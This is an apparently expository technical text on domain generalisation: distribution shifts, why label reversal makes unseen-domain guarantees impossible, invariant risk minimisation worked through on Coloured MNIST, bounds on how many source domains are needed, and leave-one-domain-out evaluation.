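Held-out data are more useful for some of these shifts than for others. Under pure label shift, the target is again a mixture, with the classes as its parts, so the tester can calculate the target error rate from the error rate for each class and the new class frequencies. For example, a classifier that misses 20% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones will err on 12.5% of examples where half the patients are ill, and on 6.5% where a tenth are. Under covariate shift, a similar reweighting is possible as long as the target's inputs also occur in the sources. The sources provide no errors to reweight for inputs that never occur in them. Under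 concept shift, the labels follow a different rule, and a low error rate on the old rule may even indicate worse performance on the target.

The kinds are also less separate than they look in the table. Suppose a finding on a scan appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Where half the patients are ill, someone with the finding has an 80% chance of being ill. Where a tenth are ill, the chance is about 31%, so the best guess changes from "ill" to "healthy". The disease looks the same in both places, but $P(y\mid x)$ has changed, so a pure label shift can also be a concept shift.

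### Reversing the labels

Take any target $P$ with two possible labels and construct another target $P'$ with the same inputs and every label reversed. Whenever $f$ is right about an example from $P$, it is wrong about its twin in $P'$. With 0-1 loss,

$$R_{P'}(f) = 1 - R_P(f)$$

A learner that sees only the sources must produce the same $f$ whichever of the two distributions is the target. The error rates of $f$ on the two targets add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more, which is no better than tossing a coin. This holds for every learning algorithm and any number of sources. If the learner chooses its predictor partly at random, the expected error rates add up to 100%. An unlabelled sample from the target doesn't help, because $P$ and $P'$ have the same inputs.

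Albuquerque and colleagues point out that for any fixed predictor there is a distribution on which it has high risk, so the learner has to assume something about the test domains.

The error bounds of domain adaptation contain the same gap. Wang and colleagues reproduce one by Ben-David and colleagues, for a source $S$ and a target $T$:

$$R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + 2\,d(P^S_X, P^T_X) + \Delta$$

Here $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of inputs, and $\Delta$ is the average disagreement between their labelling rules. If the target is the source with its labels reversed, $d$ is zero and $\Delta$ is 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%. A learner with only source data can estimate only the first of the bound's three terms.

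The argument still holds when the targets disagree only on unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't require an implausible hospital where "ill" means "healthy". Suppose 20% of the target's scans come from a new machine and are unlike any in the sources. Compare two targets that have opposite labels on those scans and agree everywhere else. In one of the two, any predictor errs on at least half of the unfamiliar scans, or at least 10% of all examples. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) makes the related point that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect generalisation beyond the inputs that the training domains cover.

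In practice, classifiers often work on unfamiliar inputs, so real domains must usually share some regularity that the argument does not assume. Theories of domain generalisation differ mainly in which regularity they use to explain this.

### Betting on a common source of domains

The two-stage model assumes that the sources and the target are drawn from the same distribution $\mu$ over domains. Reversed domains may exist, but if they were common under $\mu$, some of the sources would probably be reversed as well. This assumption helps control only the average risk across domains, not the risk in each one. If a tenth of all domains are reversed, a predictor that errs on 2% of examples in the others errs on 98% in the reversed ones, and its average risk is 11.6%. Albuquerque and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate this average usefully from a practical number of sources.

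A predictor that also receives the target's unlabelled inputs can rely on a stronger condition that Blanchard and colleagues single out, in which a domain's input distribution determines its labelling rule. If $P_{Y|X} = F(P_X)$, the predictor can apply $F$ to find the rule and then give the same answers as the best predictor for that domain. The condition excludes the reversal example, because $P$ and $P'$ have the same input distribution and $F$ can assign them only one rule.

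Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* that a sample of inputs helps only if two conditions hold. The sample must give information about the domain that the single input lacks, and the domain must give information about the label that the single input lacks. In their example, a classifier labels magnetic resonance images from scanners of different brands. If the edge of each image already reveals the brand, the sample adds nothing. It also adds nothing under pure covariate shift, where the domain gives no information about the label beyond what the input already provides. A practitioner can roughly check both conditions by training models with and without the extra information and comparing their scores.

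Experiments by Zhu and colleagues fit this pattern. On photographs, drawings and paintings, where the style hardly affects the right label, a large pretrained image model scored 98.6% with or without a description of the style. On product reviews by 1,334 unseen reviewers, adding 20 unlabelled reviews from the same reviewer raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%, a gain about as large as the reported spread of 1.1 points. On sentences where annotators often disagreed about the sentiment, adding the annotator's demographic profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%, which looks too good.

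It is surprising that age, region of upbringing and similar facts could predict a stranger's rating on a five-point scale so well. The paper's main text describes the reviewers as unseen, but doesn't describe the 878 annotators in the test data that way. If some of them had also labelled training sentences, a detailed profile could identify an individual annotator, and the 90.5% would partly be a held-out score.

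### Staying close to the sources

Albuquerque and colleagues assume instead that the target lies near some mixture of the sources. Let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ be the shares in the mixture closest to the target. They prove a bound of the form

$$R_T(f) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\,R_{P_i}(f) + \gamma + \varepsilon + \Delta$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance from the target's inputs to that mixture, $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between two sources, and $\Delta$ is again a disagreement between labelling rules. The distances depend on how well predictors from a given family can tell the domains apart.

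If the target is exactly a mixture of the sources and all domains share a labelling rule, $\gamma$ and $\Delta$ vanish and the bound is the weighted average of the source risks plus $\varepsilon$. The mixture identity already gives the risk in this case, without the $\varepsilon$, so the theorem is informative only when the target is not a mixture. The bound then depends on $\gamma$ and on $\Delta$, the term in which a reversal of labels would show up, and nobody can measure either without data from the target.

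Training on more diverse sources is still sensible advice, because it makes a new domain more likely to lie near one of their mixtures. Albuquerque and colleagues also train a representation (an intermediate encoding of the input) in which the sources are hard to tell apart, to make $\varepsilon$ small. Arjovsky and colleagues object that matching distributions can enforce the wrong kind of sameness. If one hospital really has more cases of a disease than another, a representation with the same distribution at both must lose some information about the disease.

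### Looking for a stable relation

Arjovsky and colleagues propose to assume that some relation between input and label stays the same in every domain, while others vary. They illustrate it with three quantities:

$$x_1 = \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2,\qquad y = x_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2,\qquad x_2 = y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

The task is to predict $y$ from $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $x_1$ is a cause of $y$ and $x_2$ is an effect. The best linear predictor within one domain is

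$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_2$$

With sources at $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, this puts a weight of 0.91 or 0.95 on $x_2$, because the effect $x_2$ is a much less noisy signal of $y$ than the cause $x_1$. If something in the target domain holds $x_2$ at a million, the prediction is off by more than 900,000. The rule $\hat{y} = x_1$ is less accurate on both sources, but its coefficient is the same in every domain, and changes to $x_2$ cannot affect its predictions.

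To define this in general, let $\Phi(x)$ be a representation of the input. It yields an invariant predictor if a single classifier on top of $\Phi$ is the best one for every domain at once. For the common loss functions, this amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_i}\big[y \mid \Phi(x)=h\big] = \mathbb{E}_{P_j}\big[y \mid \Phi(x)=h\big]$$

for every pair of domains and every value $h$ that occurs in both. Invariance alone is cheap, since a representation that discards everything has it whenever the average label is the same everywhere. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore looks for the lowest total risk on the sources among the representations that are invariant across them.

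The learner can check invariance only across the sources, so it must assume that the invariance extends to the target. Arjovsky and colleagues state this assumption in causal terms. A new domain may change almost anything about how the data arise, but the expected label given its direct causes must stay the same, and the noise in the label must stay within limits. A domain with reversed labels breaks the first condition, so it is not a permitted target.

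The sources also have to differ from one another, or every relation will look stable. Two random halves of one data set are therefore useless as sources. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who prepared MNIST shuffled the data so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers, as a held-out test requires. But the shuffling also removed the evidence about what varies between writers.

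### A worked example with coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST to test IRM, and it is small enough to solve by hand. Each example is made in four steps from a greyscale image of a digit.

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Reverse that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label $y$.
3. Choose a colour code equal to $y$, then reverse it with probability $p$.
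4. Paint the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Only $p$ differs between the domains. It is 20% in one source, 10% in the other and 90% in the target. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the construction, reports 30,000 images in each source, so a rule's pooled accuracy is the unweighted average of its two source accuracies.

One rule, the colour rule, answers 1 for red and 0 for green. Another, the shape rule, ignores colour and answers 1 if the digit is 5 or more.

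| Rule | Source with $p=20\%$ | Source with $p=10\%$ | Pooled sources | Target with $p=90\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

On a held-out test, colour wins by 10 points. On the target, shape wins by 65. Separate tests on the two sources would not have helped, because colour wins on each of them. Nor would a rule that uses both clues. When they conflict, colour is the better guide in both sources, so the best achievable predictor there gives the same answers as the colour rule. Actual networks behave much as the arithmetic predicts. Ordinary training reached 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the target, while a network that saw only grey images reached 73.0% on the target. (The 87.4% is above the 85% that any rule can expect on fresh examples, so the network had probably memorised some of the noise.)

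The mixture identity implies that colour predicts the label correctly between 80% and 90% of the time on any mixture of the two sources. The target's rate is 10%, far outside that range.

The only evidence in the sources that colour might be unreliable is that its accuracy changed from 80% to 90% while shape's stayed at 75%. Inferring a complete reversal from a 10-point change is a large extrapolation, and the data don't require it. Shape is the better rule exactly when colour is wrong more than 25% of the time. On a target with $p = 15\%$, the colour rule would be 85% accurate and the shape rule 75%, so a learner that ignored colour would lose useful information. Someone who expects the next domain to be much like the last two should therefore expect the invariance assumption to reduce accuracy by about 10 points.

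A learner cannot tell from the images alone that it should rely on shape rather than colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a variant in which colour, rather than the digit, has the stable relation to the label, and reports that one failure of IRM's practical version is clearest there.

Unlabelled images from the target would make a better predictor possible. Colour and shape point to the same answer in a fraction $a = 0.75 - 0.5\,p$ of all images, which a learner can measure without target labels. This fraction is 65% and 70% in the sources but only 30% in the target. Anyone who knew the formula could recover $p = 1.5 - 2a = 90\%$, reverse the colour rule, and be right 90% of the time. So this family of domains meets the condition of Blanchard and colleagues, and the resulting predictor beats the invariant one by 15 points. A learner with two sources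 would struggle to discover the formula, though, because it would have to extend a line far beyond the two nearby points that define it.

### When the stable relation is missing or insufficient

The shape rule is safe, but it isn't the best rule in any of the three domains. Coloured MNIST therefore doesn't fit one strict definition of the goal. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, look for a predictor that is optimal on every domain. A predictor must use the colour rule to be optimal on every source, but that rule fails on the target, so no predictor satisfies the definition.

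The difference comes from how the data are generated. Vuong and colleagues assume that the label depends on a causal feature, and that the domain-specific feature adds no information about the label once the causal feature is known. An invariant predictor therefore loses no accuracy in any domain. In Coloured MNIST, the colour depends on the label after noise is added, so it contains information about the noise that the shape lacks.

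Many image tasks are probably closer to the process Vuong and colleagues describe. Arjovsky and colleagues note that when people label pictures by looking at them, the picture often nearly determines the label, and in the same way everywhere, so ordinary training has a good chance of success. They expect more trouble when the label comes from elsewhere, as when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result.

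Even in the favourable case, Vuong and colleagues require the sources together to cover every value of the causal feature. If no source contains a 7, a model cannot learn from invariance which label a 7 gets. They also point out that the conditions that would guarantee generalisation cannot be verified from a few domains. A training method can only make generalisation more likely, and it can do harm if it discards information about the label to make the representation stable.

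Reddy and colleagues point to a different obstacle, hidden confounders, which influence both the inputs and the label. Suppose that within each hospital, patients who get a larger dose of a drug recover better, but hospitals with sicker patients give larger doses, and the records omit how sick the patients were. In the pooled data, larger doses go with worse recoveries. In a simulation with this kind of structure, linear regression learned the relation in the wrong direction. Reddy and colleagues report similar behaviour from IRM, group DRO and V-REx, a method that penalises differences in risk between sources. The regression recovered the right direction when it was given summary statistics of each domain's inputs, such as their mean and quantiles. Their remedy is to learn relations specific to each domain, which brings back the older version of the problem, where the predictor is given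 the target's inputs.

Their evidence that this happens in real data is weaker than it looks. In eight tabular datasets, they estimate that all four kinds of shift are present and take this as a sign of hidden confounding. Concept shift is the informative one, because covariate shift alone can produce the other three. They measure concept shift as the information the domain adds about the label once the inputs are known. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether a household receives food stamps, that quantity cannot exceed one bit, but seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13. Something must be wrong with the estimates, though concept shift may still be present.

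Another of their experiments compares sets of input variables. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, averaged 69.9% accuracy on new domains with only the variables that are clearly causes of the label, 76.7% with the arguable causes added, and 77.0% with all the variables. Using only the clear causes was a mistake here, but nearly all of the gain came from adding variables that may also be causes, so the result is only weak evidence against relying on causal relations. For a neural network and for group DRO, adding the remaining variables slightly lowered accuracy on new domains.

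Invariance can also fail while every causal mechanism stays the same. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a case in which only the prevalence of a confounder changes. For illustration, suppose a hidden condition raises the probability of the label from 10% to 90% and, independently, the probability of a visible sign from 20% to 80%. If half the people have the condition, 74% of those with the sign have the label. If only a tenth have the condition, that figure falls to 35%, so the best guess for someone with the sign changes from having the label to not having it. Whether IRM can still work then depends on whether the rest of the input contains enough stable information about the label.

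Since nobody can verify these assumptions from the sources alone, Müller and colleagues suggest at least checking the target's inputs when they arrive. Their method summarises a sample of those inputs and measures how far the summary lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data. If the distance is large, the system treats the domain as unfamiliar and switches to a more robust model. It might well do so for the target in Coloured MNIST, where colour and shape so often indicate different labels. But it would miss a target that kept the same inputs and reversed the labels, because it checks only the inputs.

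## How many source domains does the goal require?

The number of source domains usually limits what we can learn about performance on a new domain long before the number of examples does. Coloured MNIST has tens of thousands of training images, but they come from two sources and so give only two examples of how colour can relate to the label. A million more images from the same sources would show very precisely how accurately colour predicts the label in those sources, but would provide no more information about the target domain.

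### The variance of an average over domains

Suppose a predictor $f$ was chosen without using any of the data, and we want to estimate its expected risk on a new domain. We draw $N$ domains from $\mu$, the distribution over domains in the two-stage model, collect $n$ labelled examples from each, and average the $N$ error rates.

The error rate $\hat{R}_i$ measured on domain $i$ can miss the expected risk in two ways. The domain may be easier or harder than most, and the $n$ examples may be easier or harder than most within that domain. The law of total variance separates the two effects:

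$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}_i) = \mathrm{Var}\big(R_{P_i}(f)\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}_i \mid P_i)\big] = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-domain variance, which is the variance of the true risk from one domain to the next. The within-domain variance $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of the loss on a single example inside a domain. Since the domains are independent draws, averaging $N$ of them divides everything by $N$:

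$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}_{\text{avg}}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nn}$$

Collecting more examples per domain reduces only the part that contains $\sigma_w^2$. With unlimited data from each of four hospitals, $\sigma_b^2/4$ would remain.

Suppose $f$ has an average error rate of 10% across domains, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 0-1 loss, the loss on one example from a random domain has variance $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The variance between domains is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so the average variance within domains is 0.08. The table compares designs that each use 40,000 labelled examples. Its last column gives the number of examples, each from a different domain, that would yield the same precision.

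| Design | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 domains, 10,000 examples each | 5.0 points | 36 |
| 40 domains, 1,000 each | 1.6 points | 357 |
| 400 domains, 100 each | 0.52 points | 3,333 |
| 40,000 domains, 1 each | 0.15 points | 40,000 |

The usual formula for a pooled held-out test, $\sqrt{0.09/40{,}000}$, gives a standard error of 0.15 points regardless of the design. That is about right for further patients at the same four hospitals, but more than 30 times too small for the average over new hospitals.

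A between-domain standard deviation of 10 points is a plausible assumption. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of ordinary training on each domain of several image benchmarks. On PACS, the scores are 86.2% for art, 76.0% for cartoons, 95.9% for photographs and 77.1% for sketches, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points. The same calculation gives 11.6 points for OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) and 9.0 for TerraIncognita (animals at four camera sites). These are only rough estimates of $\sigma_b$, because each benchmark has just four domains and each score comes from a different predictor, trained on the other three.

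The formula also helps with planning. In the example, $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2 = 8$, so beyond eight examples per domain most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the domains. New domains cost more than new examples, though, since each hospital may need its own contract and ethics approval. If adding a domain costs $c_b$ and labelling an example costs $c_w$, the most precise estimate for a given budget uses

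$$n = \sqrt{\frac{c_b}{c_w}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

examples per domain. If adding a hospital costs as much as labelling 5,000 scans, this comes to 200 scans per hospital. (That is the best design for measuring a predictor's risk. Training one may need more.)

Adding source domains gives a more precise estimate of the average risk, but it doesn't reduce how much a new domain can differ from that average. If we use the average over the sources to predict the risk at a new hospital, the standard error is 11.2 points with four sources and 10.1 with forty. More sources can't bring it below 10 points, the standard deviation of risk between hospitals.

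### When training chooses the predictor

All of this assumed that $f$ was fixed in advance. But training searches a family of predictors for one with low average risk on the sources, and may find one that just happens to suit those domains. A guarantee therefore has to hold for every predictor in the family at once.

Blanchard and colleagues prove such a guarantee for the older version of the problem, in which the predictor also receives the target's unlabelled inputs. Their family consists of functions built from kernels, which are measures of similarity between inputs and between domains, with a limit on the size (norm) of each function. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average source loss of every function in the family differs from its expected risk on a new domain by at most

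$$C_1\Big(\frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{h/2} + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}} + C_3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

The constants depend on the kernels, the loss and the limit on the norm. The exponent $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for the Gaussian-like kernels they recommend.

Only the $C_1$ term shrinks with the number of examples per domain, because it comes from estimating each domain's input distribution from a sample of $n$ inputs. Its numerator grows slowly with $N$, since all $N$ samples must represent their domains well at the same time. $C_1$ is zero for a predictor that ignores the input distribution. The other two terms fall as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving them takes four times as many domains, however much data each domain has.

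The theorem assumes the two-stage model, with independent draws at both stages and the same number of examples from each domain. The kernels must be bounded, and similar domains must have similar representations. The loss must also be bounded, and it cannot jump when the predictor's output changes slightly. This last condition excludes the 0-1 loss, so Blanchard and colleagues use smoother substitutes for it. The theorem assumes nothing about how the domains resemble one another. If $\mu$ produces very different domains, the guarantee still holds, but the lowest achievable risk may be high.

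Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, extend this kind of result to many other families, including neural networks, with predictors that take only $x$. For losses between 0 and 1 that satisfy a similar smoothness condition, every $f$ in the family $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) \le \hat{R}_{\text{avg}}(f) + 2\mathcal{R}_{Nn}(\mathcal{F}) + 2\mathcal{R}_{N}(\mathcal{F}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2Nn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

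The Rademacher complexity $\mathcal{R}_k(\mathcal{F})$ measures how closely the family's losses on $k$ examples can follow random plus and minus signs. For typical families it falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Unlike a bound for a single domain, this bound has terms that depend only on $N$. Li and colleagues infer that overfitting is a greater risk when the goal is a new domain, so the best predictor for new domains should come from a simpler family, or be more strongly regularised, than the best predictor for known domains.

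The guarantee is very loose. At 95% confidence, the last term is 2.22 with four domains, which makes the bound uninformative because no risk can exceed 1. The term is still 0.70 with forty domains and falls to 0.05 only with about 7,900. The variance calculation gave a standard error of only 5 points with four domains, but for a single fixed predictor. Both the last term and the standard error shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt{N}$.

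Both theorems concern the average risk, which may be a poor guide to any one domain. Li and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality to connect the two. With probability at least $1-\kappa$, a new domain satisfies

$$R_P(f) \le R_{\text{avg}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\sigma_b^2}$$

For an average error rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 points, this guarantees only that at least nine in ten domains have an error rate of 40% or less, even when the average and standard deviation are known exactly.

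### Shattering domains instead of inputs

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) seek a predictor whose error exceeds a fixed limit $\tau$ on at most a small share $\gamma$ of new domains. This goal has the same form as the quantile objective. They assume that some predictor in the family has error safely below $\tau$ on every domain that $\mu$ can produce. They call the number of source domains a learner then needs the domain sample complexity.

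They measure the difficulty of the problem by the domain shattering dimension, which adapts the VC dimension. For the VC dimension, one asks how many inputs the family can label in every possible way. Here one asks on how many domains it can succeed and fail in every possible pattern. A set $S$ of domains is shattered at limit $\tau$ with margin $\eta$ if, for every subset $E$ of $S$, the family contains a predictor $f_E$ with

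$$R_P(f_E) < \tau-\eta \ \text{ for } P \in E, \qquad R_P(f_E) > \tau \ \text{ for } P \in S\setminus E$$

The dimension, written $G$ here, is the size of the largest shattered set.

If a family shatters three hospitals, it contains at least eight predictors, one for each pattern of success and failure. Good results at two of the hospitals then do not determine the result at the third. If every predictor in the family stays under the limit on every domain, the dimension is zero and the learner needs no data.

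Dwork and colleagues give a simple example with two predictors. The first errs on 30% of examples in every domain, while the second makes no errors in half of the domains and errs on 50% of examples in the rest. With an error limit of 40% and a margin of 5 points, the predictors shatter any single domain from the difficult half, because the first succeeds there and the second fails. Shattering two domains would take four predictors, so the dimension is 1.

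Ordinary training selects the uneven predictor, whose average error is 25%. That is the right choice if the goal is low average error, but this predictor exceeds the 40% limit on half of all domains. Dwork and colleagues instead minimise the largest error on any source, as group DRO does, and call this min-max ERM. This method selects the steady predictor if at least one source comes from the difficult half. With five randomly drawn sources, the chance that none does is $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

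Their upper bound covers the general case. Suppose the learner can estimate every predictor's error on every source to within $\varepsilon$, and some predictor has an error of at most $\tau-\eta-2\varepsilon$ on every domain. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the predictor $\hat{f}$ that min-max ERM selects satisfies

$$\Pr_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(\hat{f})>\tau\big] \le O\Big(\frac{G\log^2 N+\log(1/\delta)}{N}\Big)$$

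The method picks a predictor that stays under the limit on every source, but a bad predictor can do this by luck. One that fails on a tenth of all domains passes four random sources with probability $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$, and forty with probability 1.5%. In a large family, some bad predictor may pass even if each one is unlikely to. The dimension $G$ limits how many different patterns of success and failure the family can produce on a finite set of domains, and therefore how many chances there are for a bad predictor to pass by luck.

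This bound falls roughly as $1/N$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the bounds on average risk. However, it applies to a different quantity, the share of domains on which the predictor fails, and it relies on the assumption that some predictor in the family succeeds on every domain.

The matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can guarantee a failing share below the order of $(G+\log(1/\delta))/N$, or below some constant when $N$ is small. The bound applies to a stricter limit than $\tau$, such as one below about 22% when $\tau$ is 30% and the margin is 10 points. It also requires adding a few domains to the original set, namely one on which every predictor is right and mixtures of that domain with label-reversed versions of the shattered ones. Without these domains, the bound can be false. For example, if the domains share no inputs, a learner that knows the set of possible domains can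 output the predictor that is best on all of them without seeing any data, even though $G$ may be large.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that $G$ is at most of the order of $d\log(1/\eta)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, and that some families reach this bound. So any family that is learnable in the ordinary sense is learnable here too. $G$ can exceed $d$ when the margin is narrow. For example, a single cut-off on a line has VC dimension 1, but the construction in their proof shatters four domains at a margin of 1% and seven at 0.1%. $G$ can also be much smaller than $d$ when the domains resemble one another. Suppose the domains fall into $k$ clusters, and every predictor that meets the limit has an error on each domain within half the margin of its error on the centre of that domain's cluster. Then $G$ is at most $k$.

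These results cannot be used to calculate how many hospitals an actual neural network would need. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that $G$, like the VC dimension, is generally difficult to compute, and the bounds leave their constants unspecified.

### When nobody draws the domains at random

*Rural Readiness* lets an adversary choose both the sources and the target instead of drawing them at random. As before, the learned predictor has to do roughly as well as the worst predictor in the benchmark set, which consists of the predictors with error at most $\beta$ on every source.

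Here Dwork and colleagues assume only universality, meaning that some predictor in the family has error at most $a$ on every source, where $a$ is below $\beta$. This predictor need not be the best at any hospital, and its error may exceed $a$ on the target because the assumption covers only the sources. In this setting, no number of sources can guarantee a low target error.

Their bounds are therefore on the number of labelled source examples, not the number of domains. For the hardest family of VC dimension at most $d$, the number of examples needed, up to logarithmic factors, is as follows.

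| Benchmark set | Labelled source examples needed in total |
|---|---|
| Error at most $\beta$ on all $N$ sources | $\dfrac{\beta}{(\beta-a)^2}\cdot N\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)$ |
| Error above $\beta$ allowed on a share $\gamma$ of the sources | $\dfrac{\beta}{(\beta-a)^2}\cdot \dfrac{1}{\gamma}\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)$ |

The results hold when $\beta$, $\delta$ and the slack $\varepsilon$ are below 1/4, $d$ is at least $10\log N$, and $\gamma$ is between $1/N$ and 1/4. The common factor is large when the limit is close to what the universal predictor achieves. With $\beta$ at 10%, it is 40 if $a$ is 5% and 1,000 if $a$ is 9%.

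The factor $N$ in the strict version comes from a construction in which every source matters. The family contains one predictor that works at every hospital and, for each hospital, a group of predictors that fail only there, so only data from that hospital can eliminate them. The target is a population where the universal predictor makes no errors and all the others are wrong half the time, so the learner has to examine every hospital to identify the universal predictor.

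In the relaxed version, a random selection of hospitals is enough to detect any predictor that fails at more than a share $\gamma$ of all hospitals. The relaxation helps only when the number of hospitals, $N$, exceeds $1/\gamma$. If 1% of hospitals can be disregarded, for example, it helps only when there are more than 100.

In the worst case, a few labelled examples from the target don't reduce the amount of source data needed. The lower bounds hold until the target sample reaches the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, which is enough to learn without the sources. For $d=10$, $\delta=5\%$ and a slack $\varepsilon$ of 5 percentage points, that is about 5,200 examples, ignoring an unspecified constant factor. If the benchmark predictors make no errors on the target, $\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon^2$ and the figure falls to about 260. Because these are worst-case results, they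 show only that a small target sample is useless for training in some problems.

The 2026 paper also returns to randomly drawn domains, where it improves on the 2025 result. Min-max ERM needs accurate error estimates on every source, so its total number of labels grows roughly as $N$ times $d$. Dwork and colleagues use the relaxed benchmark to reduce the total to roughly $d$, regardless of the number of domains. The number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the guaranteed upper bound on the share of new domains where the predictor fails rises by at least $\gamma$. As in the variance calculation, it is better to spread a given number of labels over many domains.

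### Experiments and benchmarks

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues complicates this advice. They built a version of Coloured MNIST in which domains differ in how far the digits are rotated (in steps of 45°) and how often the colour code is reversed (in steps of 10 percentage points). In the target domain, the digits are upright and colour carries no information about the label. They trained on odd numbers of source domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of examples fixed, so more domains meant fewer examples from each. They repeated this for several random choices of sources, with three training runs for each choice.

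Accuracy on the target rose with the number of sources and then fell. The rise comes from averaging colour's reversal rates over more sources. With three sources, colour may happen to be a better clue than shape, for example if its reversal rates are 0%, 10% and 40%. With more sources, the average tends to be near the middle of the range, where colour predicts little and shape is the better clue.

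Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall to methods that require the same invariance across all sources. Each new domain adds conditions on the representation. They prove that meeting all the conditions exactly cannot increase the representation's information about the label and may reduce it. Their own method, which requires invariance only within subsets of the domains, held up better as the number of sources grew.

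However, their theoretical objective subtracts one penalty for each pair of source domains. Three sources make 3 pairs and seventeen make 136, so the penalties dominate the objective unless the user reduces their weight. The result is a warning about this training method, based on one synthetic data set and one target. It is not a reason to turn down data from another hospital, since a learner can always apply a weaker penalty.

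Most standard benchmarks have too few domains to test the effect of training on many. PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita have four domains each, and DomainNet has six. One domain serves as the target, which leaves three or five for training. The wildlife collection iWildCam is an exception, with 243 source cameras. If domains are drawn at random and the standard deviation between them is 10 points, these numbers of sources support the following conclusions about a single predictor fixed in advance.

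| Number of sources | Standard error of the average risk | Share of domains on which a predictor could fail and still have a 5% chance of passing every source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 points | 63% |
| 5 | 4.5 points | 45% |
| 40 | 1.6 points | 7% |
| 243 | 0.6 points | 1% |

Passing all three source domains is weak evidence that a predictor generalises, because one that fails on more than half of all domains could still pass those three. Training weakens the evidence further, because it searches many predictors for one that passes.

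These figures are only a rough guide for a benchmark like PACS, whose four domains are styles chosen to be different rather than sampled at random from any obvious distribution. A method that does well after training on three of them must benefit from some regularity that the styles share. Similarly, Li and colleagues argue from their bound that anyone who claims a method improves on ordinary training should either prove a faster rate of convergence or show formally that the method's predictors can extrapolate to new domains, which would probably require causal assumptions about how the data arise. If one assumes that a relation shared by the sources also holds in the target, two sources can be enough, as in the linear example of Arjovsky and colleagues.

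## How can risk on an unseen domain be estimated?

Error on a domain cannot be measured without data from it, but leave-one-domain-out evaluation can estimate it. This method hides each available domain in turn, trains on the others, and tests on the hidden one as if it were the target. How well the result predicts performance on the real target depends on whether the target differs from the available domains about as much as they differ from one another.

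### Leaving out one domain at a time

*An Electronic Medical Record–Based Prognostic Model for Inpatient Falls* describes a simple case, with patient records from five hospitals. The procedure has five steps.

1. Set aside all the records from one hospital.
2. Build a model on the other four.
3. Measure its errors on the hospital that was set aside.
4. Repeat until every hospital has been the test hospital once, which gives five models and five scores.
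5. Summarise the scores, usually by their average, and build a final model on all five hospitals.

Only the final model goes into use, and none of the five scores belongs to it. To see what their average estimates, write $f_{-i}$ for the predictor trained on every domain except $i$, and $\hat{R}_i$ for the error rate measured on domain $i$. The leave-one-domain-out estimate is

$$\hat{R}_{\text{LODO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{R}_i(f_{-i})$$

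Domain $i$ had no influence on $f_{-i}$. If the domains are independent draws from $\mu$, each term is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk that such a predictor has on a new domain, and so is their average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{R}_{\text{LODO}}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{avg}}(f_{N-1})\big]$$

Here $f_{N-1}$ is the predictor that the training method produces from $N-1$ random domains. The final model learns from one more domain, which usually helps, so the estimated risk tends to be slightly too high. The difference could matter with five hospitals, where each test model lacks a fifth of the sources, but would hardly matter with two hundred. The estimate also describes the training method's average risk over the sets of sources it might have received, so the final model's risk may be higher or lower depending on the sources it did receive.

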